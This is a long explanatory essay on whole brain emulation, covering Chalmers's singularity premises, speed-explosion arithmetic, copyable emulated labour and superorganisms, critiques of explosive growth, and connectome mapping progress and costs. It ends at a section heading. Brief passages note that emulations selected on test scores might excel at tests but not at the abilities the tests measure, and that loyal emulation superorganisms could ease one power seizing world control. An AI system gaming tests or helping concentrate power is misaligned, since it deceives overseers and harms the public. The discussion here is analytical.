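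Investors can also see AI improve. Emulation still has the clearer goal, as Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008, but progress towards it has become harder to measure than progress in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, discusses how forecasters track the computing power behind new systems, their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and the length of the tasks they can complete on their own. These measures have faults, since the best systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years and test questions leak into training data. Forecasters also disagree about what they are forecasting. In one survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Still, buyers can see whether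 this year's system writes software better than last year's. Emulation has only its first standardised benchmarks, which test how well a model predicts a brain's future activity from its past activity and its wiring.

Partial brain emulations might be useful in themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that drug researchers would want virtual test animals, and that a good model of the cortex's small circuits and learning rules might work as a general learning system. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is a danger, because nobody can reach whole emulations without first producing partial ones that AI researchers could use. If so, partial emulations would be valuable mainly as neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI, and investors might pay for the parts of the brain that improved their products rather than for a complete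 person. The worry is plausible, but today's leading AI owes little to detailed maps of brain circuits, and developers may not need them.

### What the brain's energy use proves

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the brain's capacity would need over 10 terawatts, a trillion times the 10 watts he assumed the brain uses. Engineers would have to double the efficiency of computers about 40 times to close the gap, which would take 120 years at three years per doubling.

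Sandberg disputed the figures, putting the doubling time at 1.57 years, which would shorten the wait to about 63 years. He also calculated that 10 terawatts would have powered about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second on typical computers of the time, more than most estimates for the brain. But his main objection was that the brain's energy use is weak evidence of how much energy an AI built from scratch would need, since such an AI need not work like the brain.

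A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour because human thought is slow and involves a lot of redundant activity. An emulation that sorted the list by thinking through it as a person does would have to reproduce all that activity, which an ordinary sorting program doesn't need. If intelligence depends mainly on what happens at the level of ideas and decisions, an AI built from scratch might achieve it without anything like the brain's billions of neural firings.

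Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and Sandberg cites a model in which each neural spike loses about one bit. On that basis, the theoretical minimum power for the brain's activity is well under a billionth of a watt, a limit so low that it rules out almost no designs. The brain shows that 20 watts can be enough for human intelligence, but a different design might need far less, or far more.

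Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap eight years earlier, added in a footnote that emulation makes sense for people who cannot find another way to make AI, or who want to copy existing brains for their properties or individuality. AI built from scratch has improved greatly since then, so copying particular people is now the stronger reason for emulation.

### Motives, inspection and consciousness

Chalmers calls an AI "human-based" if it is an extended human or an emulation of one. Such a system would probably start with the basic values of the person it came from, which some people see as a safety advantage. Its new circumstances might change how it applied those values, though, and an emulation that wanted to survive might come to care more about emulations than about other people. The designers of any other AI have to give it values, either by writing its goals into the program or by rewarding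 some kinds of action during training.

Today's leading systems do not fit this division neatly. Developers train them on vast quantities of human writing, so they carry human traces without copying any brain. They can discuss jealousy or fairness because people have written so much about both. In this respect they resemble the diary model with millions of diarists. But no single writer's memories unify such a system, and developers then reward some answers over others, so its motives may not be those of anyone who wrote the text. It would still not count as human-based AI under Chalmers's definition.

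Operators could inspect an emulation far more closely than a living brain, because they could pause it, copy it and read the state of any neuron. Developers can do the same with a trained network, but have found that they can see every number in it without understanding what the numbers do. Neuroscience would offer some guidance to an emulation's structure, but changing an emulation would be riskier than changing a trained network, because a mistake could damage a person. Chalmers notes that developers of a trained network can try to improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

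A digitised mind has a stronger initial case for being conscious than an AI built from scratch. The person scanned was conscious, and Chalmers holds that a system which duplicates a person's internal computational structure, as well as her outputs, will also duplicate the important internal aspects of her mind. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue will disagree. But a language model is trained on what people have written about pain, so it might output a claim to be in pain whether or not it felt anything. The same claim from a digitised mind would come from a copy of the processes that led the original person to complain when she was hurt.

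## The argument from a digitised mind to a Singularity

A perfect digitised mind would only be as intelligent as the person scanned, so it takes further steps to get from there to a Singularity. In 2010, Chalmers set them out as numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. For a digitised mind, the argument runs:

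1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
5. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, unless what Chalmers calls a defeater prevents it. He defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades to keep the prediction conservative.

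A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent beings. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, because people or machines might not want to continue or might prevent others from continuing. The definition must be narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if anything that prevented a Singularity counted as a defeater. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. When he discussed the matter at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Digitised minds could provide another defeater because they would start with human motives, and an engineer asked to design her own replacement might refuse.

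### Objections to the first three premises

Chalmers bases the first premise on biology. Every organ seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to think the brain is different. A dualist who thinks a nonphysical mind acts on the brain would disagree. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness. He finds little evidence for this strong form of it, though he doesn't claim to have refuted it.

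The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanism but argues that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes. This would support the claim that there will be AI but weaken the rest of the argument, because such a device would not be ordinary software. Nobody could simply copy it to another computer or speed it up by running it on a faster one.

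Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies this, according to Awret. Francis Heylighen, an AI researcher, objects that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers answers that engineers could simulate the body and surroundings too, though this would take more computing. He guesses that models of individual cells, their connections and their plasticity will be very good by 2100. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its environment. He admits that these guesses "are not science", but they show that his argument depends little on emulation arriving soon.

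The third premise is hard to reject if intelligence is defined by behaviour alone, as Chalmers stipulates. An emulation that behaved like a person of average intelligence would then be AI by definition, whether or not it was conscious.

### A better copy is not a cleverer one

Emulation causes trouble for the fourth premise. Chalmers defends this premise with the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. If an extendible method produced the first AI, its makers could soon extend the method and get AI+. Programming and machine learning seem extendible, because programmers can nearly always improve a program and developers can improve a learning algorithm. Human reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers observes, better sex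 does not produce babies who are geniuses.

Chalmers groups brain emulation with reproduction. A crude emulation might forget things or reason badly, and better scans and models would make it more intelligent, but only until it matched the original. After that, greater accuracy would copy the original's limits more exactly. He concludes that "brain emulation will not on its own suffice for AI+" and that some other path would have to supplement it.

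He still accepts the fourth premise, because emulation only has to help people find an extendible method. Emulated researchers on fast computers or in large groups might find one sooner than people could. Engineers might alter emulated brains to make them more intelligent. Experiments on emulations might also teach neuroscientists enough about thinking to design something better.

One objection is that human intelligence may be a local maximum, where every small change to the brain would make it worse even though much better minds are possible. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because a mind can be changed in so many ways, and because designers can jump to a very different design if they can identify a better one. His answer works less well for edited emulations than for AI in general, because an editor has to start from an existing human brain and make changes that leave it working. If digitised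 people instead engineered an entirely different design, they would be building AI from scratch.

### Faster running

Chalmers stipulates that greater speed alone is not greater intelligence, so a digitised mind on a fast computer is not AI+. But in his later reply, he suggests that enough speed and enough copies might come close to AI++. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He says such a being would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so hundreds of emulated geniuses would each have to run that many times faster than a person to match it.

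The speed explosion described earlier, in which each doubling takes the engineers two years of their own, subjective time, is supposed to lead to such speeds. In outside time, the nth doubling takes 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ years and the first n together take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. Small changes to the assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Outside time for 10 doublings | For 20 doublings | In the long run |
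|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes two subjective years | Just under 4 years | Just under 4 years | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| The same, but hardware can never run more than 1,024 times faster | Just under 4 years | Never | Constant speed |
| The same, but each doubling also needs six months of experiments in outside time | 9 years | 14 years | One doubling every six months |
| Each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before | 20 years | 40 years | One doubling every two years |

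A fixed limit on speed would end the series of speed-ups, but digitised engineers who reached it would still do over a thousand years of thinking in every calendar year. Physics sets such a limit somewhere. At a millionfold speed-up, a neuron's spike would last a billionth of a second. Light travels 30 centimetres in that time, so parts of the model that had to exchange signals within the length of a spike could be no further apart than that.

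Experiments that run in outside time are a more serious problem for the argument. By the tenth doubling, the engineers would be thinking 512 times faster than people, and would do their two years of thinking in about a day and a half. They would then wait six months for the results, which would feel like 256 years to them. Growth would still be fast, but only exponential, so speed would never become infinite. The engineers could spend some of the wait designing better experiments or replacing them with calculations. But someone would still have to build and test the faster chips, and thinking faster doesn't shorten physical steps such as heating a furnace.

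IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* responds to Sandberg's list of possible limits on how fast intelligence can amplify itself, which includes experiments, the time light takes to carry signals, investment, economic growth and software complexity. The article claims a "clear refutation" of the case against an intelligence explosion. As the table shows, though, a limit can rule out the infinite version of the speed explosion and still allow change far faster than anything people have experienced.

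### Copying, editing and superorganisms

A project with one excellent digitised chip designer could make a thousand copies as soon as it could pay for the computers, but they would not necessarily do a thousand times as much research. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, Sandberg (2010) doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 working on the same problem for ten. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Digitised researchers could partly get round this by running faster. At ten times human speed, a thousand of them would do ten years' work in one year, in the right order.

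Identical researchers might also think of the same things. Readers raised this objection to *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author. The co-author answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented AI researcher. Copies of Ava would start with no new ideas or training, but they could retrain and diverge. A company that hired ordinary engineers would have to accept less and less able ones as the talent ran out. One critic agreed that a few Avas would be worth having, but thought that a company staffed only by Avas would entrench her blind spots, since science depends on disagreement between different personalities. He also doubted that AI would ever resemble a "little guy in the computer". A digitised mind would be very much like one, so the comparison with Ava suits emulation better than it suits language models, and scanning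 more people would remedy her blind spots.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how experimenters might improve emulations as well as copy them. They could give thousands or millions of copies of one emulation different kinds of education, test them all and use the best as the starting point for the next generation. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. The experimenters would delete the failures and use the freed computers for new attempts.

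This procedure could supply the extendible method that emulation lacks. It works like selective breeding, so the experimenters would need to recognise when a change helped but not understand why. Improvement is easier to recognise in some abilities than in others. Testing arithmetic takes minutes, but finding out whether someone does original research can take years, although an emulation could live through those years quickly. Experimenters who selected for test scores might produce minds that were good at tests but not at the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

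The procedure also depends on emulations that agree to their own deletion, or on experimenters who don't ask. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some people might already qualify. A soldier willing to die for her country might do so any number of times if other copies could carry on with her life, and some people would regard the deletion of a copy a few hours old as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman thinks superorganisms would have several advantages over emulations that cared mainly about themselves:

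- Operators could save an emulation when she was rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks of under an hour.
- For longer work, a copy could first learn what the job required. Operators would then save her again and use that version for the remaining subtasks.
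- Copies from one saved state would start with the same loyalties, which operators could test exhaustively. If every copy agreed to deletion after a limited time, experience would not change those loyalties.
- Piracy would ruin an ordinary firm that had spent a fortune on a better emulation. A superorganism that shared its members' aims could trust them not to make unauthorised copies.

If emulations competed freely for computers, even a modest advantage could let superorganisms outbid the rest. Shulman expects that superorganisms would then make up most of the population unless some authority prevented it. He also thinks their uniform loyalties would make it easier for one power to take control of the world, or for several powers to enforce a treaty.

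Saved states do not make anyone more intelligent. Shulman compares their effect to a one-time multiplier, since an emulation can be at most fully rested and alert. Only the experiments with education and editing could build on earlier gains, and education may soon stop producing them. Chalmers reports that a teacher in one of his audiences parodied Good's argument by imagining a "superteacher" who could teach even better teachers, who could then teach still better ones. Nobody expects a teaching explosion, perhaps because pupils' brains limit what teaching can do. A digitised pupil with an unaltered brain would have the same limits, so the route to AI+ depends mainly on editing. Nobody knows how much intelligence small edits to a human brain could add.

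### An economy whose workers can be copied

Hanson expects very fast growth even if digitised minds never become more intelligent. In economic models, output usually depends on both machines and labour, and each extra machine adds less output if the number of workers stays the same. In one textbook version, output is proportional to K^⅓ × L^⅔, where K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. Doubling only the machines raises output by 26%, while doubling the workers as well doubles output. Investors can order more machines whenever they like, but it takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker. In Hanson's growth model, a new worker is a computer running a copied program, so labour becomes as easy to produce as machines.

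The growth rate then depends mainly on how soon a new worker earns enough to buy the next. If a computer running an emulation earned its own price in a month, and its owner spent all the earnings on more computers, the number of workers would double every month. According to Shulman, Hanson's work suggests that whole economies might double every few weeks or less. At 3% annual growth, an economy takes about 23 years to double. If it doubled every three weeks, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year.

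A year like that is unlikely because copies would bid down wages and bid up the price of computers as they multiplied, so each new worker would take longer to pay for itself. The economy could then grow only as fast as mines, power stations and chip factories could produce more of everything, including more of themselves. Digitised workers could design and run these, but much of the work would still happen at ordinary physical speeds. The model gives good reason to think copyable labour would greatly speed up growth, but predicting a doubling time of weeks also requires assuming that the physical economy can keep pace.

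Hanson accepts Chalmers's premises, according to Awret, but he bases his forecast more on long-run economic trends than on Good's loop and prefers to track what groups can do. He also complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade and culture develops too, so people might eventually reach AI++ without any machines. Chalmers answered that at that rate people would gain only 90 points in 300 years, which might count as AI+ but falls well short of AI++.

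An economy of ordinary digitised people would transform human life, but it would not be a Singularity, since none of its members need be more intelligent than a human. It could still lead to one, because a society with thousands of times today's output could do far more research into how to make better minds.

### The technology that comes last

A digitised mind requires scanning, modelling and computing, and the change it brings will be more abrupt if scanning or modelling is the last of these to mature. The reasoning comes from *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), which considered what would happen if the software for AI proved harder to develop than the hardware. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing its makers can afford, and they can add copies only as computers get cheaper. If software is the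 obstacle, computers will keep improving while researchers work on it, so when they succeed there will be enough spare computing to run many copies, or very fast ones, at once. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". Salamon (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, gives it as one reason to expect a rapid transition after the first human-level AI.

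Sandberg points out that the overhang applies to emulations too. With three technologies, there are three cases:

| Last to mature | The first emulation | What would probably follow |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Uses a whole project's computers, and may run slower than a person | Copies and speed increase gradually as computers get cheaper |
| Modelling | Runs on computers much better than it needs | Many fast copies at once, and perhaps emulations of everyone whose brain has already had an adequate scan |
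| Scanning | Runs on ample computers, with a model already tested on animals | Many fast copies of the first person at once, but other people only as quickly as scanners can work |

Suppose that running one emulation would cost a project its whole budget today, that the cost halves every two years, and that scanning is already good enough. If neuroscientists complete the model now, the project can run one emulation. If they take another twenty years, the cost will have halved ten times, and the same budget will pay for 1,024 copies on the first day.

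In the talk, Sandberg and Shulman concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a Singularity that is both late and smooth. Sandberg thought an abrupt one would be dangerous, because society would have little time to prepare and whoever reached it first would have a strong advantage. He suggested that researchers might avoid this by working harder on scanning and neuroscience, so that emulation arrived while computing was still the main limit. But he warned that they might get stuck on the neuroscience and end up with the same overhang. This becomes more likely each year that computers improve and models of neurons don't catch up.

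The analysis assumes that the first emulation works. If early emulations were confused or couldn't learn, researchers might spend years repairing them, which would give society a warning. But the repairs would still count as modelling, and computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

### The case against explosive growth

Good's loop could also continue without raising intelligence much. Chalmers's fifth premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks the most serious worry is diminishing returns. Suppose a mind 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one that is only 5% more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Even if the series continued forever, the total gain would be about 21%. Chalmers replies that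 small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. For example, the computer pioneer Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person of his time designed nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the Turing example proves very little. It comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many generations. Thorstad also objects that intelligence is not the same as design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet could not have done his work. This second objection could help the case for digitised minds, because engineers could copy people with Turing's gift for design without first making anyone more intelligent. But the copies would only help the loop if they could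 produce better designers than Turing.

Thorstad argues that the Singularity requires extraordinary growth sustained over a very long range, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model closely fitted the history of world population, but it projected an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth in intelligence to slow too.

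Research gets harder as it proceeds. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Engineers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains how Thorstad uses this growth to dispute the claim by Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, that roughly constant effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months.

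An eighteenfold rise over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took around 14% more work than the one before. If speed became harder to improve at the same rate as transistor counts did, engineers whose own speed doubled every time would still complete each doubling faster than the last. The series would add up to a little under five years instead of four, a delay of months. The speed explosion would slow to ordinary exponential growth only if difficulty rose much more steeply, with each doubling requiring twice the work of the last.

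Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are more damaging. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Digitised engineers who have to wait for experiments would face this kind of limit. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so they cannot keep shrinking for long. Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. This matters less for emulations at first, because twice the computing power could run twice as many workers, or the same number twice as fast. But the results of their research might still grow more slowly than the workforce.

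Bostrom suggests that progress would be easy just after the first successful emulation, because engineers could simplify the model to make it run faster and could scan other people. Thorstad finds this plausible, but says it gives no reason to expect improvements large enough, or lasting enough, to produce superintelligence. This fits Chalmers's point about extendibility, since both improvements make emulated labour cheaper or more varied but neither makes an emulation more intelligent than the people scanned.

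Defenders of the Singularity have replied mainly by weakening the claim. *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. It also uses evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model to show that strong growth is possible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety. Both works deal with AI that contributes to AI research, and the speed at which trained networks improve is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could improve a human brain.

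The weaker claim may still suit digitised minds well. A few thousand copies of good researchers, running a hundred times faster than people, would add hugely to the world's research even if every later gain were small. They might well find a way to AI+, but probably by designing a new kind of mind, as Chalmers suggests, rather than by perfecting their own. According to *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of his paper, Thorstad thinks a Singularity is unlikely and suggests postponing judgment on the hard questions about uploading until people understand its basic science better.

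## Whether a human brain can be scanned and made to run

The basic science has gone furthest in animals with very small brains. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mammal's brain, and no emulation of any animal reproduces more than a small part of what the animal does. To emulate one human brain, engineers would have to complete nine steps:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
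2. Cut it into thin slices, swell it in a gel, or both.
3. Image every part of it finely enough to show the synapses.
4. Trace each neuron through the images and list its connections.
5. Identify the molecules that affect how each neuron and synapse works.
6. Use this map to set the model's parameters, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how easily each neuron fires.
7. Run the model on a computer.
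8. Connect it to a real or virtual body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.
9. Compare its activity and behaviour with those of a living brain.

With animals, experimenters also try to record the brain's activity before the first step, both to set parameters and to check the result.

### Cutting, imaging and tracing

Researchers preserve an animal's brain by pumping a fixative through its blood vessels as they kill the animal. A human brain would need the same treatment at death or very soon afterwards, because tissue starts to break down once its blood supply stops.

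Light microscopes blur together objects less than about 250 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) apart. The gap at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons, the neurons' output fibres, are about 50 nanometres wide. Researchers therefore use electron microscopes, which form images with electrons instead of light. They want each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, to be 10 to 20 nanometres across.

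Technicians first stain the tissue with heavy metals that make the cell membranes stand out. In one method, they cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and pass an electron beam through each. In another, they image the surface of a block, use an ion beam to remove a layer 5 to 20 nanometres thick, and image the new surface. Software then aligns the pictures and stacks them into a three-dimensional image.

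The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and capture up to about 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of them would need about four years to image a mouse brain. They cite an estimate that imaging a human brain would take 30,000 electron microscopes ten years. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

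Tracing is harder still, because an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. Software that lost the axon once in every 100,000 images would follow the whole millimetre correctly about 61% of the time, but would almost never follow an axon ten centimetres long without a mistake. A single mistake can attach half of one neuron to half of another.

People therefore have to proofread the software's work. In 2018, researchers who traced some of the first neurons in a complete set of fly brain images spent 11.2 hours on each. The FlyWire project, which completed the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, took 33 person-years to proofread all 139,255 neurons, or well under an hour each. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated in shape, and experts who corrected neurons in a sample of human cortex spent more than three and a half hours on each.

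### Swelling the brain and labelling its neurons

Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, physically enlarges the tissue being imaged. Technicians soak a slice of preserved brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it. They then loosen the proteins and add water, which makes the gel swell evenly in every direction and carry the tissue's molecules with it. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to resolve them.

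A 2025 method called LICONN used this degree of expansion to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex. It also let researchers label chosen proteins in the same tissue, including those that form gap junctions. These are direct electrical connections between cells, and electron microscopy often misses them. But imaging about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would need almost 900,000 years to image a human brain.

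Protein barcoding reduces the tracing errors. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to carry the genes for 18 proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a combination of them. Coloured antibodies then show which proteins each fragment of a neuron contains. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 262,144 possible combinations. A human brain has more neurons than that, so some would share a combination, but two fragments with the same combination on either side of a small gap probably belong to the same cell. In a sample of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than labelling in a single colour.

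Barcoding would be much harder to use on people, because the neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive. A person would need gene therapy that reached nearly every part of the brain some time before death. Without barcoding, engineers would have to rely on better tracing software.

### Progress from worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution | Neurons recorded at once |
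|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 302 | About ten connectomes | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 80%, once a second |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Cell by cell in the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About one million, twice a second |
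| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 with a single probe |

Researchers spent fifteen years mapping the connectome of the worm C. elegans, which they published in 1986. They traced its neurons by hand with coloured pens and combined sections from several worms. Forty years later, no one has faithfully emulated a worm. One of the best attempts, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the neurons in detail and puts them in a virtual body that zigzags towards food. Its makers could check their model neurons against electrical recordings for only five representative cells.

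Experiments on living worms help explain why the wiring was not enough. In 2023, researchers measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating neurons one at a time with light and watching how the others responded. The signals often did not follow the paths the connectome suggested, because worm neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. The problem may be smaller in other animals, since worms depend unusually heavily on these chemical signals and few of their neurons fire spikes.

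Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at work. They have recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours and preserved its brain to map its wiring. Another group traced about 3,000 neurons in a fish's brainstem and built a simple model of the circuit that holds the eyes still. The wiring came from one fish, but the model correctly predicted how strongly each population of neurons would respond to eye position in recordings from twenty others.

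The fruit fly gives the best evidence that wiring can predict function. Shiu's 2024 model, which Eon Systems later connected to a virtual body, takes its connections from FlyWire and has only one adjustable number, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. Shiu's team chose this number so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the proboscis neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to sugar, water, bitter tastes or a touch on the antennae, and which of them the fly needed for feeding or grooming.

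The researchers tested the model's predictions in living flies by recording neurons, silencing them and activating them with light. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct, which may be the source of the figure claimed for Eon's fly. The model's results also suggested that one group of taste neurons, whose role had been unclear, inhibits feeding.

That is impressive for a model in which every neuron has the same electrical properties. But the tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits, and the team had used one of them to set the synaptic strength. Unlike a real brain, the model is also inactive until someone stimulates it. So the result shows that wiring explains much of how short paths from sensation to movement work, but it is weaker evidence about activity that a brain produces by itself.

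Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, tried to infer the missing parameters of the fly's visual system from the task it performs. The system repeats the same small circuit many times, so they could extend the wiring of two mapped regions to a model of about 45,000 neurons. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the unknown parameters until the model could estimate how things were moving in clips from an animated film. The trained model's neurons resembled real ones in ways that the training had not specified. For example, the neuron types that detect motion in living flies also responded most strongly to particular directions of motion in the model. The match depended on the model having the correct wiring and the correct excitatory and inhibitory synapses.

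Motion detection suits this method because neuroscientists know what those neurons are for. Nobody could specify a comparable task for a whole human cortex, and a model trained to do a person's job would not necessarily have the same parameters as that person's brain.

A consortium called MICrONS has mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before preserving the tissue, its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same animal's visual cortex while it watched videos, for almost twenty hours in all. By January 2025, they had proofread only about 1,700 axons. The next projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or about 2% of a mouse brain.

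The human sample also measures about one cubic millimetre and came from the temporal cortex of a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in 1.4 petabytes of images, but the original release included only 104 proofread cells. A whole human brain has more than a million times the volume.

### What a human connectome would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion and a mouse connectome $7 billion. The mouse figure is near the low end of a 2023 forecast by the Wellcome Trust, a foundation that funds health research, of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

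Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the authors of the 2025 report, claims that there is now a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. The main reasons are expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research that proofreads neurons. The table extends these figures to the human brain:

| Cost per neuron | Mouse connectome | Human connectome |
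|---|---|---|
| $16,500, as for the worm | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $100, as for larval zebrafish | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.43, if the mouse costs $100 million | $100 million | $123 billion |
| One cent | $700,000 | $860 million |

The human figures are probably too low because most costs depend on the amount of tissue, and a human brain has about twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain and about seventeen times as much as a zebrafish larva's.

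The $100 million estimate for the mouse may be too low as well. According to the essay, PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns an hour, so proofreading a brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take over seven million hours. If people have to work those hours, paying them $14 an hour would exceed the whole estimate before any imaging. If PATHFINDER can do most of the work alone, the estimate is much more plausible.

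Even so, cost does not rule out a human connectome. A large government or industry could spend a hundred billion dollars, and the price per neuron has already fallen by a factor of more than 100. But that fall took about forty years, and the price per neuron would have to fall by another factor of 70 to get from the zebrafish projects to the proposed mouse project. Nobody has yet shown that the cheaper methods work on a whole mammalian brain.

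### Why a connectome will not run by itself

Someone with the complete wiring diagram would still have to work out what each connection does. Suppose one synapse releases its chemical half the time a spike arrives, and each release raises the next neuron's voltage by one unit. Another releases its chemical a quarter of the time, but each release raises the voltage by two units. Both raise the voltage by an average of half a unit per spike, so an experimenter who measured only the average could not tell them apart. But they could behave differently when several spikes arrive in quick succession, because the first synapse would use up its supply of chemical sooner.

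A brain has trillions of such unknowns, and they can compensate for one another. A weak synapse onto an excitable neuron may have the same effect as a strong synapse onto a less excitable one. Very different values can therefore fit the same recording but give different results when a drug, an injury or a new experience changes the circuit.

Experimenters can narrow the possibilities with optogenetics. They add genes for light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons, switch those neurons on or off with light, and watch how others respond. They can use the connectome to choose which pairs of neurons to test. In a fly, only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so experimenters can skip the rest if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other.

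Researchers would still need to see how the neurons respond. Calcium imaging, the usual way to watch many neurons at once, makes a cell glow when calcium enters it, but the glow is too slow to show separate spikes in many kinds of neuron. Voltage imaging is fast enough, but the most ambitious recordings in zebrafish cover only a quarter to a third of the brain. No recording of any animal has yet reached 90%.

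In a large brain, tissue scatters the light used to record neurons and hides the deeper ones. Researchers also cannot use optogenetics to map a living person's brain, because they would have to alter neurons genetically and shine light deep inside the skull. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. If they are right, engineers will have to infer a digitised person's parameters from preserved brain tissue rather than from a recording of the whole original brain.

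### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

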